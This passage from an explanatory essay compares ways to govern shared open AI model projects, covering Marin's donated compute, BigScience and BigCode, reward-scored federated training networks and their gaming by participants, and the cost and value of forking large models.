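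Marin has also relied on gifts. Its early models used chips from a Google research programme. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, announced a gift of computing power from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Jen-Hsun (Jensen) Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia.

Gifts can influence a project even when the donor gives no orders. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team received 768 Nvidia chips in July and wanted the best possible model by December. Every week, the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than starting at once. The chips and the deadline helped determine the model's size and architecture, though neither Dial nor Hall reports that a donor asked for a particular design.

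A project that can move to other hardware has some independence, because it has more than one possible sponsor. Marin's 32-billion-weight model started on chips that Google could reclaim at any time, and moved to older, dedicated ones when the first kind became scarce. For the 2026 run, the team did a lot of work to convert all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

Stockfish depends less on any single donor because many volunteers run its test games. If someone supplying 10% of the computing left, the same tests would take about 11% longer. Projects that need thousands of linked chips can't spread the risk so easily. They can ask a sponsor to promise that, if it withdraws, it will give six months' notice, provide one last training run, and transfer the project's name and accounts. Such an agreement would have given InstructLab's contributors more options.

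### Four other ways to run a shared project

These arrangements differ most in who can say yes to a change and who pays for the training.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's open laboratory | A central team | Open Athena and donors of computing power | Language models with 8 to 535 billion weights |
| BigScience and BigCode | Research working groups and their organisers | Public research bodies and partner companies | BLOOM, StarCoder and StarCoder2 |
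| Automatically scored networks | Software, under rules that people choose | Participants, usually in return for a reward | Some language models, and many untested designs |
| Independent forks | The owner of each fork | The owner or its customers | Separate models with no common release |

Marin's experience suggests a small central team can get a lot done. The Google Open Source Blog reports that one person kept the 32-billion-weight training run going on most days. The finished model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. By September 2026, Marin had grown from one full-time employee to ten. Its 535-billion-weight model finished pretraining on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of the published date.

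Marin publishes its plans, data recipes and results, but outsiders took a long time to become important contributors. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model released in October 2026, as the first Marin model to include substantial work by researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Marin was then about two years old. The outside researchers taught Snowball to correct its own mistakes, trained a version for coding, and improved how it operates a computer through typed commands. By the project's own estimate, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

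Snowball also shows how a central team can accept trade-offs that a committee might block. The team made more than 100 versions after pretraining, and the released one descends from a chain of 14 models. Feuer describes each generation as an overall improvement, although most versions got worse on at least one test. Accepting such losses is a sensible way to develop a general model quickly, but under the hospitals' rules, a large enough loss at one site would stop the release.

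BigScience organised more than 1,000 researchers to build BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Between 2021 and 2022, working groups prepared the data, design and tests, and trained the model on a French public supercomputer. BigCode, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the programming model StarCoder in 2023 and let programmers ask for their code to be left out of the training data.

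BigScience and BigCode both brought in expertise that no single laboratory had, but they were better suited to producing a model than to maintaining one. BigScience released a fine-tuned version of BLOOM later in 2022, but no regular updates followed. BigCode produced a second generation in 2024, with ServiceNow, Hugging Face and Nvidia each training one of three sizes. Despite the wide collaboration, the final training still depended on the partners that had the chips.

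### Letting software score contributions

Some networks try to replace reviewers with automatic scoring. Participants train on their own computers, and software rewards them according to its estimate of how much each update improves the shared model. In 2025, a network on the Bittensor blockchain trained a language model with 1.2 billion weights this way, without controlling who could join.

Scoring is fast, but paying for a high score gives people a reason to fake one. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) cites an attack in which participants earned two to three times the normal reward with updates that only looked useful, while the model's accuracy fell by 20% to 40%. People may also submit the same update repeatedly or divide it among fake accounts.

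Their proposed remedy is to reward only the part of an update that goes in a new direction. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that earlier updates have already explored, the new part of an update $u$ is

$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

Suppose earlier updates changed only the first of two weights. An update of (3, 4) then earns credit for (0, 4). Submitting the same update again earns nothing, because both directions have now been explored. Splitting the update among 100 accounts doesn't increase the credit, since the software measures all the updates together.

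An update in a new direction may still be useless. In a model with 20 million weights and 1,000 explored directions, only about 0.005% of a random update's squared length would lie in those directions on average, so pure noise would count as almost entirely new. An honest contributor's update would earn nothing if it moved the model further in an explored direction, even if the model still needed to move that way. The network therefore has to test whether updates help, and people have to choose the test.

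In Onobhayedo and Oamen's system, a committee of computers runs such safety checks. In their example, the committee has seven members and can tolerate two dishonest ones. The system also fixes the rules before each round, so nobody can relax a fairness limit after seeing the results.

Nobody has yet built their system. They cite a 2024 review that found fewer than five blockchain-based systems of this kind in sustained use at a meaningful scale. That review is two years old, and the Bittensor example shows that such training is possible, but this is still weak evidence for letting a score alone decide what goes into a medical model.

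### When anyone may propose but one group decides

A small group can control an open project in practice. InstructLab's contributors could propose additions, but this did not give them the power to keep the project running. A sponsor that controls the computing budget can also refuse to fund a training run that a committee has approved, so the charter should state who controls that budget.

An open licence doesn't prevent this. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) present an open specification for recording the evidence behind an AI system's answers. Both belong to the organisation that develops the system they tested it on. That organisation also wrote the two programs used to check the records. The programs agreed on every check in two artificial examples, but Ozturk and Aydiner acknowledge that this isn't independent confirmation. Anyone may copy and reuse the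 specification, but that gives them no say in what the next official version requires.

Insiders can also keep control without meaning to. Before the 535-billion-weight run, Marin had trained two large models with no sudden jumps in error. Dial reasoned that Marin would lose the benefit of that evidence if it switched to a very different design, so the switch would need a larger expected gain. This caution was reasonable, because raising one learning rate by 20% in a small test model increased the largest jump in a measure of training stability from about six times the typical value to about 60 times. But favouring proven designs also favours the people who made them, because outsiders rarely have the chips to prove an alternative.

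A project can reserve some computing power for outside proposals. It can also publish how often it accepts proposals from insiders and from outsiders separately. If it accepts 80% of insiders' proposals and 30% of outsiders', the insiders may be better prepared, but if the gap remains among proposals that passed the same tests, the committee should have to explain it.

Mushkani recommends quotas, rotating maintainer positions, and published figures on who takes part. Mushkani also suggests a "prompt strike", in which authors temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest misuse and make everyone notice the loss. Contributors to a trained model can't do this, because the model keeps what it learned from them, so they can only refuse to help with the next version.

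### Is the freedom to fork a real check?

People who dislike a project's decisions can copy the model and develop it separately. If that threat is credible, maintainers have a reason to listen. It is credible in chess because training a network is fairly cheap. In 2021, the company ChessBase sold Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different network. Stockfish's developers sued over the terms of their licence, and the two sides settled in 2022. The case shows that a competing version is practical, but that its distributors may still have legal duties to the original project.

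For a large language model, the cost depends on what the dissenters want to change. Marin planned about 80 days of training on 768 chips for its largest model:

$$768 \times 80 \times 24 \approx 1.47 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, repeating the run would cost about $7.4 million, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. A fork that only added a skill might need 1% of that computing, or about $74,000. A university could afford that, but it probably couldn't afford a new run to remove a disputed dataset or replace the tokenizer.

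Groups can afford to act on some larger disagreements if they can retrain from a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Marin publishes its checkpoints, data recipe and code. A group that objected to data introduced in the last fifth of Marin's training run could repeat only that part, for about $1.5 million. Few other projects make this possible. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

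A fork also needs reviewers. If two forks each receive the same 30 submissions a month and divide the five reviewers between them, the total work doubles to 360 hours a month, but the reviewers still supply only 100. Users then have to choose between two models that improve more slowly, unless the forks share their tests and some of the reviewing.

So forking protects people who need a variation more than it protects people who want to change the shared model's foundations. A project can strengthen that protection by publishing its checkpoints and data recipe before a dispute begins. Contributors should be wary of a project that answers every complaint with "you can always fork it" but keeps either one private.

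### Which arrangement suits which project

When a project has a clear measure of success and tests that take few resources to run, it should base most decisions on the results and have a few maintainers handle exceptions, as Stockfish does. Paying people automatically for good scores needs more caution, because even a good test may fail once people can make money by gaming it.

High stakes justify a slower committee with strict minimum scores, recorded votes and members who represent the people at risk. The delay does harm, as the 144 wrong answers show, so the committee also needs deadlines and a way to suspend a faulty release quickly.

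Projects that use private data usually need a federation with a contract. The ability to leave can give members more power than in a public project, because a hospital that leaves takes its future data with it and nobody else can replace its patients. The contract should therefore give each site a say over the losses its own patients might bear. A small hospital will still have less bargaining power than a large one.

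When training is very expensive, a paid central team is the most practical choice, provided it publishes its plans and tests proposals on a small scale first. A temporary collaboration like BigScience suits a single ambitious model. If users need different things and adapting a model is cheap, independent forks will often serve them better than a long argument over one common release.

Many projects meet more than one of these conditions. The hospitals' X-ray model involves private data and high stakes, but it is small enough for the partners to retrain, so a committee can run the whole process. A large medical language model would also need a central team to manage its training. That team shouldn't approve its own releases, because it would struggle to reject a bad result after spending millions of dollars on a training run. A separate committee whose members' jobs and funding don't depend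 on the model's release should make that decision.
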